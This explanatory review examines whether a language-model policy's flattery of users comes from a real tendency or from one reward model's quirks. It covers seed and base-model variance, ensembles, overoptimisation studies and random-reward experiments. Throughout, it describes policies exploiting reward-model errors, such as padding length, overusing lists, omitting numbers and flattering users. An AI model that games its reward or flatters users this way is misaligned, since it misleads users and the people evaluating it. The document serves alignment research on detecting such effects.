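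Changing only the fine-tuning seed can visibly change a reward model's scores. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models from the same two-billion-parameter Gemma model with the same data and settings. The ten gave widely varying scores to a single correct answer about who created Superman. This is limited evidence of disagreement, because Bradley–Terry scores are meaningful only relative to other scores for the same prompt. Comparing how the ten models ranked several answers would have avoided this problem.

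Reward models with similar average scores can also differ widely in one area. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) trained a reward model with five seeds, which also shuffled the data, and tested it on *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) that covers six areas such as factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. The overall score varied by about 0.011 across seeds, but the score in one area, which the paper associates with subtle differences in preference, varied by 0.072. Scores for flattery could easily vary widely too, because a flattering answer and a plain one may contain the same information, and few benchmark questions test the difference.

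### Disagreement grows during training

Eisenstein and colleagues also tracked agreement during reinforcement learning on the summary task. Every 2,000 steps, they sampled five summaries per prompt from the policy and measured how well pairs of reward models agreed on how to rank them. Agreement fell during training, particularly when the penalty for leaving the reference policy was weak, and it was lower between reward models with different pretraining seeds than between those that shared one. Training may also make a policy's summaries more alike, which would make their order harder to agree on and could explain part of the fall.

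The scores of the finished policies are stronger evidence of disagreement. The researchers scored the policies' summaries with a larger T5 reward model, which was trained on the same preferences and was right on 79.5% of held-out pairs. When they trained policies on individual 220-million-parameter reward models and cut the penalty weight λ from 0.1 to 0.01, the larger model's average score fell from −0.40 to −1.78. With three-billion-parameter reward models, the same cut raised the score from 0.79 to 1.73. So beyond some point, policies that improved their score on the small reward model scored worse on the larger one, even though both models had learned from the same preferences.

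*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the method from a statistical viewpoint, explains that a reward model's errors can be small on average over the comparisons it was trained on but large and positive for some other responses. Optimisation makes high-scoring responses more likely, so the policy's output concentrates on these overrated ones. The reward model's accuracy on the original comparisons gives little indication of how accurately it scores them.

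A reward model's accuracy can fall even before the policy starts producing responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. Bai and colleagues found that accuracy on held-out pairs dropped as they raised the minimum score that both responses had to exceed. They suggest that good responses are harder to tell apart, rarer in the training data and closer together in score. A policy that has learned to score well produces mostly pairs of this kind.

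### One reward model for each half of the data

Bai and colleagues also ran an early test of disagreement, varying the preference data rather than the seed. They split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, on one reward model and scored them with the other throughout training.

In every case the two scores were close at first but later separated, and the reward model used for training gave the higher score. In the paper's highlighted run, they separated after about 150,000 training samples. The researchers conclude that the policy had begun to exploit errors specific to its reward model. Larger reward models were more robust, and policies trained with small ones eventually scored poorly on the 52-billion-parameter model.

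The size of the gap is hard to interpret because the design biases it in both directions. Training each reward model on only half the comparisons probably made its errors larger, and so made the gap too big. But both reward models came from language models with the same pretraining, which Eisenstein and colleagues argue made the gap too small. Bai and colleagues themselves warn that the two reward models may fail in the same way.

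Still, the test is inexpensive and needs no new ratings. The company could split its existing comparisons in half, train a reward model on each half, and use one of them to train a policy with reinforcement learning. If the policy's flattering answers scored well on that reward model and badly on the other, the flattery would probably depend on that sample of ratings or on chance in training. If both scored the flattery highly, the company would learn only that two reward models built from the same pretrained model agreed when trained on different halves of the data.

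### A different base model

The comparisons so far mostly stayed within one family of language models. A team that wants a new reward model often downloads one or starts from another published model, which changes far more than changing the seed does.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten leading public reward models, six built on Meta's Llama models and four on Google's Gemma. It used each model to score single words as answers to 27 variations of the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and 27 about the worst thing. The words came from a dictionary that psychologists developed to measure two dimensions of values. Agency words, such as "success" and "freedom", concern individual goals, while communion words, such as "love" and "family", concern relationships.

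When the question was about the greatest thing, the Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. When it was about the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The effects were medium-sized, with standardised differences of 0.40 to 0.43. The Llama-based models still had more communion words than agency words among their ten top-scoring words, with averages of 3.7 and 2.3. The Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words.

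The ten models also differed in their training datasets, methods and size. Three of the four Gemma-based models had 27 billion parameters, while no Llama-based one had more than eight billion. So the researchers trained their own reward models from a three-billion-parameter Llama and a two-billion-parameter Gemma, using identical comparisons and settings. The same difference appeared between these models. On a dataset of about 77,000 comparisons, it was largest at the start of training, shrank, and levelled off about a third of the way through without disappearing.

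The researchers also trained reward models on between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons from another dataset. More data narrowed the gap between the two reward models, but closing it took roughly 100,000 comparisons. The choice of dataset made little difference. The researchers traced the original gap to the underlying language models, because Llama and Gemma already assigned different probabilities to the same words, both after instruction tuning and after pretraining alone.

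Two exceptions show that 100,000 is not a general threshold. In the same experiments, a reward model based on Alibaba's Qwen favoured communion words even more than the Gemma-based one did, and the gap between it and the Llama-based model didn't shrink during training, even with the largest amount of data. Two public reward models called GRMs, one based on Llama and one on Gemma, also still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons. Christian and colleagues point out that the GRM training method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, so it may also preserve the base model's biases.

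The controlled experiment used fixed seeds, so it does not show how much the gap would vary if the researchers trained each reward model again. The threshold comes from a handful of single runs and could change with new seeds. The experiment also used one-word answers, which are very different from the paragraphs a policy writes, and the researchers did not train policies to see whether a preference for "freedom" carries over.

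### Scores for a relative's writing

Malik and colleagues found that reward models also score text slightly higher when it comes from their own base model or a close relative. They collected answers to 977 prompts from eight language models and had groups of reward models based on Tulu, Llama and Qwen rank them. Tulu is a family of open models that the Allen Institute for AI trained from Llama. Some of the eight models may have written better answers, but every group ranked the same answers, so quality cannot explain why one group placed a model's answers higher than another group did.

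The effect was small but statistically significant, and it held when the researchers separated the reward models by training data. Reward models trained on the Tulu preference data, which include responses from a Tulu model, also ranked Tulu's answers higher than those trained on a different dataset did.

This complicates cross-scoring, in which a team scores one policy's outputs with other reward models. If the company's policy and its original reward model come from the same base model, a replacement reward model from another family may score the policy's answers lower even if they contain no flattery. The company can partly correct for this by also scoring answers from the reference policy, which has the same base model, and comparing how much each reward model's score changes from the reference policy to the trained one.

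### Changing the seed or changing the family

Reward models that differ only in their pretraining seed have the same architecture, pretraining data and training method, so differences between them show how much chance contributes. Switching from Llama to Gemma changes all three, and usually the token vocabulary and later training as well, so the comparison can't show which change caused a difference in results.

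Adding seeds also doesn't average out differences between model families. Christian and colleagues compared word probabilities for every pairing of seven Llama 3 models with three Gemma 2 models. The models ranged from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. In all 21 pairings, "Freedom" was relatively more likely under Llama and "Love" under Gemma, and the gap tended to grow with size. A pattern this consistent is unlikely to be an accident of one pretraining seed. Five new seeds of a Llama reward model would probably all share the family's tilt toward agency, so a team couldn't detect the tilt from how closely they agree.

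Reward models built from different model families can have similar overall scores but differ substantially in particular areas. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from Qwen and Llama models of similar size on the same combined preferences. The best Qwen-based model averaged 73.3 on *RewardBench 2*, and the best Llama-based model averaged 72.8. But the Qwen-based model scored about ten points lower on safety (79.8 against 89.6) and about ten points higher on mathematics (71.6 against 61.7).

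The same researchers also used reward models to train policies, always starting from the same fine-tuned Tulu model. The next table compares reward models trained on the same preferences with the same settings but built from different language models. The last two columns give average benchmark scores for the answers chosen by best-of-16 and for the policy after reinforcement learning.

| Reward model started from | Preference data | *RewardBench 2* score | Best-of-16 | Trained policy |
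|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | Tulu | 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| Llama Instruct | Tulu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Tulu | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Llama Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

The Llama-based reward models had higher accuracy and chose better answers in best-of-16, but they produced worse policies. On the combined data, the policy ended at 54.5, barely above the 54.1 it started from. The gaps of 3.1 and 5.9 points look too large to be chance, because the paper also lists two pairs of reward models with identical settings, and the resulting policies differed by only 0.8 points in one pair and 1.3 in the other. Two pairs is a small sample, but it is rare to be able to compare a change of base model with something close to a repeat.

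Tulu and Llama Instruct descend from the same pretrained Llama model and differ only in their later training, so "family" is a loose word for what changed in this experiment. But a reward model from a different branch than the policy was still a poor match for it. A large effect therefore doesn't require different pretraining, and two reward models with "Llama" in their names may differ more in practice than that suggests.

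Benchmark accuracy would have led the company to the wrong choice here, and it was also misleading in another study. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) trained three small language models with various reward models and found that a reward model's accuracy on *RewardBench 2* prompts correlated negatively with the quality of the resulting policy. The paper attributes this to testing reward models on prompts unlike those used to train the policy.

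A mismatch like this could also mislead the company about what caused the flattery. Suppose it replaces its reward model with one from another lineage, trains a new policy and finds that the flattery has gone. The original reward model might have been at fault, or training with the new one might have changed the policy so little that it stayed close to a reference policy that seldom flattered. Before blaming the original reward model, the company should check how far the new policy moved from the reference and whether it improved at the tasks the training was meant to teach.

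## If several reward models agree, is the result safe from their errors?

A company that doesn't trust any single reward model can train several, called an ensemble, and combine their scores. If one member overrates flattering answers and the others don't, the combined score will overrate them less. But combining scores can't correct an error that every member makes, and reward models trained on the same preferences, often from the same pretrained model, can easily make the same errors.

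### Combining the scores

Eisenstein and colleagues tried four ways of combining five reward models' scores for a response. The mean is the simplest, but one very high score can raise it. Extreme scores have little effect on the median. The minimum is high only if every model scores the response highly. The mean minus the standard deviation lowers the score of any response that the models disagree about.

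Most of these rules work only if the reward models' scores share a zero point, which Bradley–Terry training leaves arbitrary for each prompt. Suppose one model gives a flattering answer 3 points and a plain one 1, while another gives them 0 and 1. The minimum favours the plain answer, by 1 to 0. Adding 5 to both of the second model's scores leaves its preferences unchanged, but the minimum now favours the flattering answer, by 3 to 1. The shift also makes the standard deviation misleading, because the models' scores differed only on the flattering answer before it and differ more on the plain one afterwards. Only the mean gives the same comparison in both cases, with the flattering answer half a point ahead.

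Eisenstein and colleagues solved this by adding a small penalty on the square of the sum of the two scores in each training pair, which centres the scores on zero. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares methods for estimating reward models' uncertainty, calls this step crucial and notes that practitioners often overlook it.

### Improving a policy or testing a finding

Once the company has five reward models, it can train one policy on their combined score, hoping to get a better policy. Or it can train five policies, one on each reward model, and compare how much they flatter. Only the second approach tests whether the flattery depends on the reward model.

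Suppose the five reward models score flattering answers above plain ones by −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5 points. If λ is 0.5 and the reference policy flatters 10% of the time, solving the training objective exactly for each reward model gives policies that flatter 4%, 10%, 23%, 45% and 69% of the time. A single policy trained on the mean score flatters 23% of the time. That figure does not show that the choice of reward model can change the rate by 65 percentage points, and it is lower than the average of the five rates, which is 30%.

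Repeating the ensemble run with five new reward models wouldn't reveal the full variation either. If the reward models' errors are independent, averaging five scores divides the variance of the error by five, so policies trained on different ensembles will resemble each other more than policies trained on different single reward models. The company's original finding came from a recipe with one reward model, so repeating the ensemble run would test a different recipe.

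Banerjee and colleagues designed a training method to make results less variable. It scales the penalty for leaving the reference policy by the variance of the ensemble's scores, so the policy must stay closer to the reference where the members disagree. They trained 80 small GPT-2 policies this way and 80 with an ordinary penalty, all on the mean score of the same ten-member ensemble. They then scored the results with a larger reward model. The average scores, 0.34 and 0.31, were not significantly different, but the variance between policies fell from 0.076 to 0.012, and the share of policies that scored below the reference policy fell from 29% to 5%.

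That benefits a developer who will train only one policy. Someone who wants to know how much the ordinary recipe varies needs the 0.076, but that figure leaves out variation from the reward model. All 160 policies used the same ensemble, so the differences between them came from chance in reinforcement learning.

The ensemble was also less varied than ten separate reward models would be, because the researchers partly trained one reward model, froze everything except its final layer, and trained ten versions of that layer. The ten versions still disagreed about how far apart to score the better and worse answers to a prompt, so they didn't differ only in their zero points. The paper also proves that its approach makes a policy less likely to end up worse than the reference policy, but the proof assumes that reward errors average zero and are independent from one response to another, which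 rules out the errors that ensemble members share.

### An optimistic result

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested ensembles using a seven-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human raters. The gold model labelled the comparisons used to train much smaller reward models, then scored the responses that those models selected or that a policy wrote after being trained against them. Overoptimisation showed up as a falling gold score while the small reward model's score kept rising. Each ensemble had five members that differed only in the initial values of their final layer and the order of their training data. The researchers also ran a version with 25% of the labels flipped at random, to imitate disagreement between human raters.

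They tested three rules for combining the reward models' scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. In best-of-n with up to 12,500 responses per prompt, the minimum and the variance penalty showed no overoptimisation, but the mean overoptimised when the labels were noisy. All three rules beat the average single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

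In reinforcement learning, using the lowest of the reward models' scores and penalising variance between their scores both reduced overoptimisation. Adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 to either method eliminated it without notable loss of performance. With a single reward model, eliminating overoptimisation required a KL penalty 20 times as large, which significantly reduced performance.

With noisy labels, the variance between ensemble members during reinforcement learning grew about 2.5 times when the policy trained on the mean, but only by about 20% when it trained with the variance penalty. A policy trained to avoid responses that the members disagree about will mostly produce responses that they agree about, so their agreement in any later check is partly a result of the training.

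The gold model both labelled the data and judged the results, so any systematic fault in its preferences counted as correct. Random label errors tend to cancel out over thousands of comparisons, but a bias shared by most human raters, such as a liking for flattery, would not. This design couldn't have shown whether an ensemble would help with that kind of bias.

### A more negative result

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences for two of their three tasks and compared two types of five-member ensemble. Members of a fine-tuning ensemble share a pretrained model but have different fine-tuning seeds, while members of a pretraining ensemble have different pretraining seeds. For summaries, the researchers used best-of-n with three-billion-parameter reward models and averaged the scores within each ensemble. Summaries chosen by a single reward model beat the reference policy's summaries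 85.3% of the time on average. Fine-tuning ensembles raised this to 87.3% and pretraining ensembles to 90%.

Splitting a score into c + p + f helps explain the difference. A fine-tuning ensemble averages out only f, the part due to the fine-tuning seed (about 11% of the variance here). A pretraining ensemble also averages out p, the part due to the pretraining seed (about 13%). With five members, the first removes 37% of this seed-related variance and the second removes 80%. The gains in win rate, 2.0 and 4.7 points, are in roughly the same proportion. Neither ensemble changes c, the part all the models share.

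The win rates come from the larger T5 judge, which was trained on the same preferences as the reward models. Its scores showed that reinforcement learning often overoptimised single reward models and fine-tuning ensembles, but overoptimised pretraining ensembles only when the members were the smallest size. The researchers then used a different judge, a PaLM 2 language model that had not been trained on these preferences. It also rated ensembles above single reward models, but its win rates fell as policies moved further from the reference, which indicated more overoptimisation. The larger T5 model apparently had some of the same errors as the reward models it was used to check. The company would face the same risk if it checked its policy with one more reward model trained on its own ratings.

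The more cautious combination rules made little difference. The mean was usually best or close to it, and the minimum was generally worse than the alternatives. This doesn't necessarily contradict Coste and colleagues, because the two studies used different models, data and amounts of training. But the company's ratings come from people, so the results on human preferences are the better guide.

### Errors that every member shares

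Eisenstein and colleagues also looked for behaviors that ensembles failed to prevent. They trained policies using pretraining ensembles of 770-million-parameter reward models and using the individual members, then compared the policies' output with the preference data.

- **Lists.** About 8% of the assistant replies in the preference data were in list format, whether raters had preferred or rejected them. After reinforcement learning on the ensemble, about 50% of the policy's replies were lists.
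- **Length and copying.** Raters had slightly preferred longer summaries. Training on the ensemble doubled the length of the policy's summaries, and also doubled the longest sequence of characters they had in common with the source.
- **Missing numbers.** Policies trained for factual accuracy put fewer numbers in their summaries. A summary that leaves out a figure can't get it wrong.

As with length, all the members had the same effect on the use of numbers. The effect on lists varied more, with lists rising to about 50% for three of the five members. This variation was visible only in the separate policies, not in the policy trained on the mean score.

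Pretraining ensembles failed here even though their members were the most varied in the study. The researchers point out that ensembles can estimate uncertainty well near the decision boundary, where the data don't make clear which response is better, but underestimate it far from the training data. Reinforcement learning can move a policy's responses into regions where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

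Suppose, for example, that raters slightly preferred longer summaries but never saw one over 40 words, and each reward model learned to add a fixed number of points per word. The number differs between reward models, but it is positive for all of them because they were fitted to the same comparisons. Their scores are further apart at 80 words than at 40, but they all score the longer summary higher. If the points per word have a mean of a and a standard deviation of s, adding L words raises the mean score by aL and the standard deviation by sL. The mean minus the standard deviation therefore changes by (a − s)L, so if a is larger than s, it keeps rising as the policy adds words.

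A penalty on the variance works differently, because the variance grows with the square of the length. If w is the weight of the penalty and we measure L from a length at which the members agree, the combined score changes by aL − ws²L² and peaks at L = a/(2ws²). So the penalty would eventually stop the summaries from growing, but at a length that depends on how much the members disagree, not on what readers want.

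### Does disagreement predict error?

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, had already found that disagreement is a weak guide to error. They fine-tuned each ensemble from a single pretrained language model, giving each member a new final layer and a random half of the comparisons. When they used the ensemble to choose which pairs of summaries people should label next, picking the pairs on which members disagreed most worked no better than picking at random.

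To find out why, they trained one reward model on all the human comparisons and treated its predictions as the truth. They then trained ensembles on labels sampled from those predictions and measured how well disagreement between members predicted the size of the ensemble's error on each pair. The rank correlation was about 0.25 with three members and never exceeded 0.36, even with 42. The ensemble therefore got many pairs badly wrong even when its members agreed.

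Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too similar because they shared a pretrained model, and suggested pretraining several models. Eisenstein and colleagues' win rates support that suggestion, but the errors their reward models shared show that changing the pretraining seed isn't enough. The correlations were measured only on summaries, and might be higher on a task with more varied responses.

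### Cheaper ensembles have more in common

Pretraining five models costs too much for most teams, so researchers have looked for ensembles that need less compute. One approach trains low-rank adapters (LoRA), which are small sets of extra parameters, while the main model stays frozen. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (2024) gives each member its own adapter and final layer. This did not work well on a model that had never learned to predict rewards, so the researchers first fine-tuned the shared model on some of the preference data. All the members therefore inherit any errors the shared model learned at that stage.

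*Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) found that ordinary adapter ensembles estimated uncertainty poorly, probably because the adapters were too alike. The researchers added a term to the training loss to push the adapters apart. This may make the ensemble a better training signal, but the spread between its adapters doesn't estimate a variance component, because they are no longer a random sample of the reward models the company might have ended up with.

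*RewardUQ* compared adapter ensembles with three other methods and found that none was consistently best. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that train only a small addition to a frozen model did much better when that model was already a reward model. Starting from a reward model again gives the ensemble members more in common. The paper tested accuracy and calibration on benchmark comparisons and did not train policies.

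*WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) averages the parameters of several reward models instead of their scores. This gives a single reward model, so reinforcement learning takes no more compute than usual. The reward models must share their pretraining, because averaging the parameters of unrelated networks generally doesn't produce a working one. They differed in data order, learning rate and dropout, and sometimes in which fine-tuning checkpoint they started from. A policy trained with the average of six reward models beat one trained with the best single reward model in 79.4% of comparisons, as judged by the same language model that had labelled the training data.

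In the paper's simplified analysis, averaging the parameters reduces errors that only some training runs learn. If each run has a probability p of learning to use some feature of a response, a very large ensemble gives that feature a weight proportional to p, while parameter averaging gives it a weight proportional to p². A quirk that one run in ten learns gets a weight of 0.1 in the ensemble and 0.01 in the averaged model. A feature that every run learns keeps its full weight in both. Ramé and colleagues therefore expect their method to reproduce a length bias that all the members share. Averaging also produces only one score, so the company would have no disagreement between models to measure.

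### Collecting new preferences

Reward models share extrapolation errors because nobody has compared the kinds of response that the trained policy writes. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied a direct remedy, repeating the whole cycle of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In each of four rounds, they sampled pairs of responses from the latest policy, labelled them with the gold model that Coste and colleagues had used, trained a new reward model and trained a policy on it.

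The reward model's scores moved closer to the gold scores with each round. The gains faded after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. The most reliable approach was to train each reward model on the comparisons from every round so far and restart the policy from the original reference. When training instead continued from a policy that had already overoptimised, the policy often failed to recover.

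Wolf and colleagues also tried combining the reward models from successive rounds. With 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging their scores or their parameters did no better than using the latest one alone. With 160-million-parameter models, ensembles came close to the results from pooling all the comparisons.

For the company, this means asking people to compare the new policy's flattering answers with plain ones. If raters reject the flattery, the old reward models had extrapolated wrongly, even if they agreed closely. If raters prefer it, the problem is what the company asks them to judge, and another round of the same ratings would reinforce that problem. The experiment couldn't test this second case, because its gold model was right by definition in every round.

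### What the company can infer

If the company trains one policy on each of five reward models, and some policies flatter much more than others, beyond what chance in reinforcement learning would explain, then the flattery depends at least partly on the reward model, and the original result was to that extent an artifact. If all five policies flatter about equally, the result is harder to interpret, because its meaning depends on what the reward models had in common. The next table shows whether the policies are likely to differ or agree for each source of flattery. In the last column, each reward model learns from a different group of raters but starts from the same pretrained model.

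| Source of the flattery | New fine-tuning seeds | New pretraining seeds | New raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's fine-tuning seed | Differ | Differ | Differ |
| Reward model's pretraining seed | Agree | Differ | Agree |
| Tastes of one group of raters | Agree | Agree | Differ |
| Pretraining data shared by all the reward models | Agree | Agree | Agree |
| Reference policy | Agree | Agree | Agree |

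For most teams, the easiest version of the test is to fine-tune five reward models from one pretrained model on one set of ratings. Disagreement between the resulting policies would be good evidence of an artifact, but agreement would rule out only what the first row describes.

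## How can a policy tendency be told from an artifact of one reward model?

The company's policy might flatter users because its reward model scores flattery too highly, but the reference policy, the preference data or the training algorithm could also be the cause. The training objective is a good place to start, because its exact solution separates the reference policy's contribution from the reward's.

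### The starting point plus the reward

Training maximises the expected reward minus λ times the KL divergence from the reference policy. The exact solution, as described earlier, multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/λ) and rescales. For a single prompt, that gives

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/λ) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving this for r(y) and substituting the result into the objective gives

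λ log Z − λ · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term is the same for every π. The second is never above zero and reaches zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the optimum. For any two responses, Z cancels:

log[π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)] = log[π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] + [r(y₁) − r(y₂)]/λ.

The left-hand side is the log odds of writing y₁ rather than y₂. Training starts with the reference policy's log odds and adds the reward gap divided by λ.

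Suppose λ is 0.1 and the model can answer each prompt in only two ways, one flattering and one plain. The reference policy flatters 10% of the time, so the odds are 1 to 9. If the reward model scores the flattering answer 0.2 points higher, the odds rise by a factor of e² and the trained policy flatters about 45% of the time. If the scores are equal, the rate stays at 10%. If the flattering answer scores 0.1 points lower, the odds shrink by a factor of e and the rate falls to about 4%. We can't tell the cause from the final rate alone, because a reference policy that flattered 45% of the time would also end at 45% if the two answers scored equally.

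Real prompts have many possible flattering and plain answers, so the average score of each kind is not enough to predict the outcome. Suppose half the flattering answers score 0.2 points above the plain ones and half score 0.2 below. The average gap is zero, but the exponential boosts the high scorers by more than it reduces the low ones, so the rate of flattery rises from 10% to 29%.

Real training may not reach this optimum, because developers usually stop after a limited number of steps. Progress is slow if the reward model gives similar scores to all the policy's likely responses. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance of those scores to the power −1/3. Some recipes also drop the KL penalty, as Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) do for training on mathematics in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*.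 With λ at zero, the optimal policy always gives the highest-scoring response, so how much a behaviour grows in practice depends on when training stops.

### Tests that need no new policy

The company should first measure how often the reference policy flatters, using the same conversations, prompt format and sampling settings as for the trained policy. Format alone can change results greatly. When Liu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, on the 500 competition problems in the MATH-500 benchmark, it solved 69.0% from the bare question, 50.6% with its own chat template and none with another developer's template. Training that starts from the chat-template score can gain many points just by getting the model used to the template. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, concluded that most of this model's apparent gains from reinforcement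 learning came from adapting to the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found similar discrepancies when they compared accuracy figures in reinforcement-learning papers with those from official releases and standardised evaluations.

The next step is to score matched responses, which differ only in the behaviour. Someone adds flattery to plain answers and removes it from flattering ones, and each reward model scores both versions. The edits go in both directions because an edit can leave other traces that affect the score. The average difference in score estimates the reward gap, and dividing it by λ roughly predicts how far training should move the log odds. If the predicted rate of flattery is 20% but the policy flatters 45% of the time, the reward model's direct preference for flattery probably isn't the whole explanation.

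*One Bias After Another* (2026) uses this approach to test for length bias. A language model rewrote mathematical solutions at two to three times their length while keeping the answer. One reward model, based on the older language model DeBERTa, picked the correct solution over an incorrect one 84% of the time when the correct one was verbose, but 50% when it was concise. A Llama-based reward model showed the opposite pattern, picking the correct solution 56% of the time when it was verbose and 81% when it was concise. A policy trained on either could change its length for reasons unrelated to correctness, and the two policies might change in opposite directions.

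Best-of-n then shows whether the preference affects which of the reference policy's own responses gets picked. Suppose that policy flatters 10% of the time and the company draws 16 responses per prompt. A reward model whose scores are unrelated to flattery will pick a flattering response about 10% of the time. One that always ranks flattery first will do so whenever at least one of the 16 responses is flattering, which happens 81% of the time. The company can see where each reward model's rate falls between these two figures, or below 10% if the model penalizes flattery. Because best-of-n uses only the ranking of the scores, the result doesn't depend on their scale or on λ. Best-of-n also involves no policy updates, so the training algorithm can't have caused the result.

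### Training on several reward models

Best-of-n can miss behaviours that emerge only with more optimisation, so the company also needs to train policies. It should train them against several reward models, including the original, with at least two policy seeds for each. The spread between policies that share a reward model shows how large a gap chance alone could produce.

Retraining on the original reward model matters because the company started this investigation after one policy flattered a lot. Some of that flattery may have come from chance in the training run as well as from the reward model, in which case any new run would tend to flatter less, even with the same reward model. Similarly, if the original reward model and its four replacements were interchangeable, the original would still produce the most flattery one time in five.

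The reward models' scores also need a common scale. Multiplying every score by ten has the same effect as dividing λ by ten, so if two reward models have the same preferences, the one with more widely spread scores moves the policy further. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* therefore normalises its reward models before comparing them. The company could divide each reward model's scores by their standard deviation over the reference policy's responses.

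Cross-scoring helps explain any differences that appear. In its basic form, the company scores every policy's responses with every reward model and subtracts the reference policy's score under the same reward model. A policy that gains a lot under its own reward model and little under the others has probably exploited errors specific to its own. But an average score reflects everything that training changed, not only flattery. A policy that became both more useful and more flattering could gain under every reward model because it is more useful.

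A sharper version of the test is to take flattering answers from the trained policy, edit out the flattery and have all the reward models score both versions. If only the original reward model scores the flattering versions higher, the flattery looks like an artifact of that model. If all of them do, the company should suspect the preference data or something else the reward models share. If none does, the reward for flattery itself can't explain why it spread, though flattery might have come along with some other feature that scored well.

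Cross-scoring doesn't show what training on another reward model would have produced. A reward model might score flattery slightly above plain answers but bullet points far above both, so a policy trained on it would learn to write lists. Cross-scoring is most useful alongside the new policies and can't replace them.

Reward models trained on the same ratings or built on the same base model can share errors. The company should therefore add some trained on other raters' judgements and some built on another base model, preferably changing one at a time. With two sets of ratings and two base models, it can train four reward models, one for each combination, and see whether flattery depends on the ratings or the base model.

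### When the same reward model has different effects

A reward model can produce a behaviour in one policy and not in another. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves this with an extreme case where a reward model gives one good response a high score and every other response the same low score. A policy that sometimes writes the good response soon learns to write it more often. A policy that almost never writes it gets nearly the same score for everything it samples and hardly learns at all, even if its responses are just as good on average. If a second reward model gives the high score to a different response, the second policy can be the one that learns quickly while the first hardly learns.

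The paper's experiments used four public reward models to train several small Pythia and Llama policies, with three runs for each combination, and a separate reward model to represent true quality. Which reward model worked best depended on the starting policy, and it wasn't always the most accurate one. One Gemma-based reward model spread its scores most widely for every starting policy. The policies trained on it increased their reward the most, but because it was inaccurate, they did not end up with the highest true quality.

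In another of the paper's experiments, a reward model ranked every pair of responses correctly but gave all the responses similar scores. The policy trained on it improved more slowly than policies trained on reward models that ranked about a third of the same pairs wrong. Before swapping in a new reward model, the company can check for this problem by measuring how much the new model's scores vary across the reference policy's responses to the same prompt.

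To look for an interaction between policy and reward model, the company can train from two reference policies with each of two reward models, again with several seeds. It should compare changes in log odds, because the same reward gap adds fewer percentage points to a policy that starts at 1% than to one that starts at 10%. If a reward model took one policy from 10% to 45% but left the other at 1%, its effect would depend on the policy. The two policies might write different kinds of flattery, only one of which scores well, or the second might flatter so rarely that training never reinforces it.

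### What happens when the reward is random?

Training with a random reward shows how much the rest of the training setup can change a policy on its own. A coin-flip reward contains no information about the response, so an algorithm that follows the true gradient of expected reward should leave the policy unchanged on average, although individual runs can drift.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, ran this test on Qwen2.5-Math-7B using group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt and calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The advantage determines how strongly an update makes that response more or less likely. Rewarding correct answers raised accuracy on MATH-500 by 29.1 percentage points, from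 49.4%. Assigning rewards by coin flip raised it by 21.4 points, and rewarding plausible wrong answers raised it by 24.1.

Someone who trained only with correct rewards would have credited them with the whole gain, though about three quarters of it was possible without them. The results also depended on the starting model, as Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse with random rewards. Even for the Qwen model, rewards other than those for correct answers changed scores by only −0.4 to +4.5 points on AIME 2025, a competition held after developers had collected the models' training data.

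Shao and colleagues traced part of the gain to a tendency the Qwen model already had. Before training, it wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, though it couldn't run the code. Those answers were right far more often than the rest. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share to about 95%. Without any training, starting each answer with a sentence saying that the problem would be solved in Python raised accuracy by 15 points. The random rewards had apparently strengthened an existing tendency that happened to help. A tendency such as flattery might grow in the same way.

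Researchers still disagree about why this happens. *Spurious Rewards*, in its later conference version, attributes it to clipping, a rule in GRPO that stops an update from pushing a token's probability further once it has moved by more than about 20%. For a token with probability 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6. Above 0.6, the rule blocks increases but still allows decreases, which creates a downward bias, and below 0.4 it creates an upward one. A token with probability 0.85 can't reach its upper limit of 1.02, so clipping can only bias it upward, and likely tokens tend to become more likely.

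Experiments by Oertell, Zhan and colleagues also point to the algorithm as the cause. On the same Qwen model, performance under random rewards stayed flat with two algorithms that follow the true gradient more closely, but changed considerably with GRPO and the older proximal policy optimisation (PPO). In a simple choice between two equally good options, GRPO also drifted toward the one that was more likely at the start. But Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found that clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens in their runs on the Qwen model. Performance often improved in their runs without clipping and got worse in some runs with it, which is hard to reconcile with clipping being the main cause.

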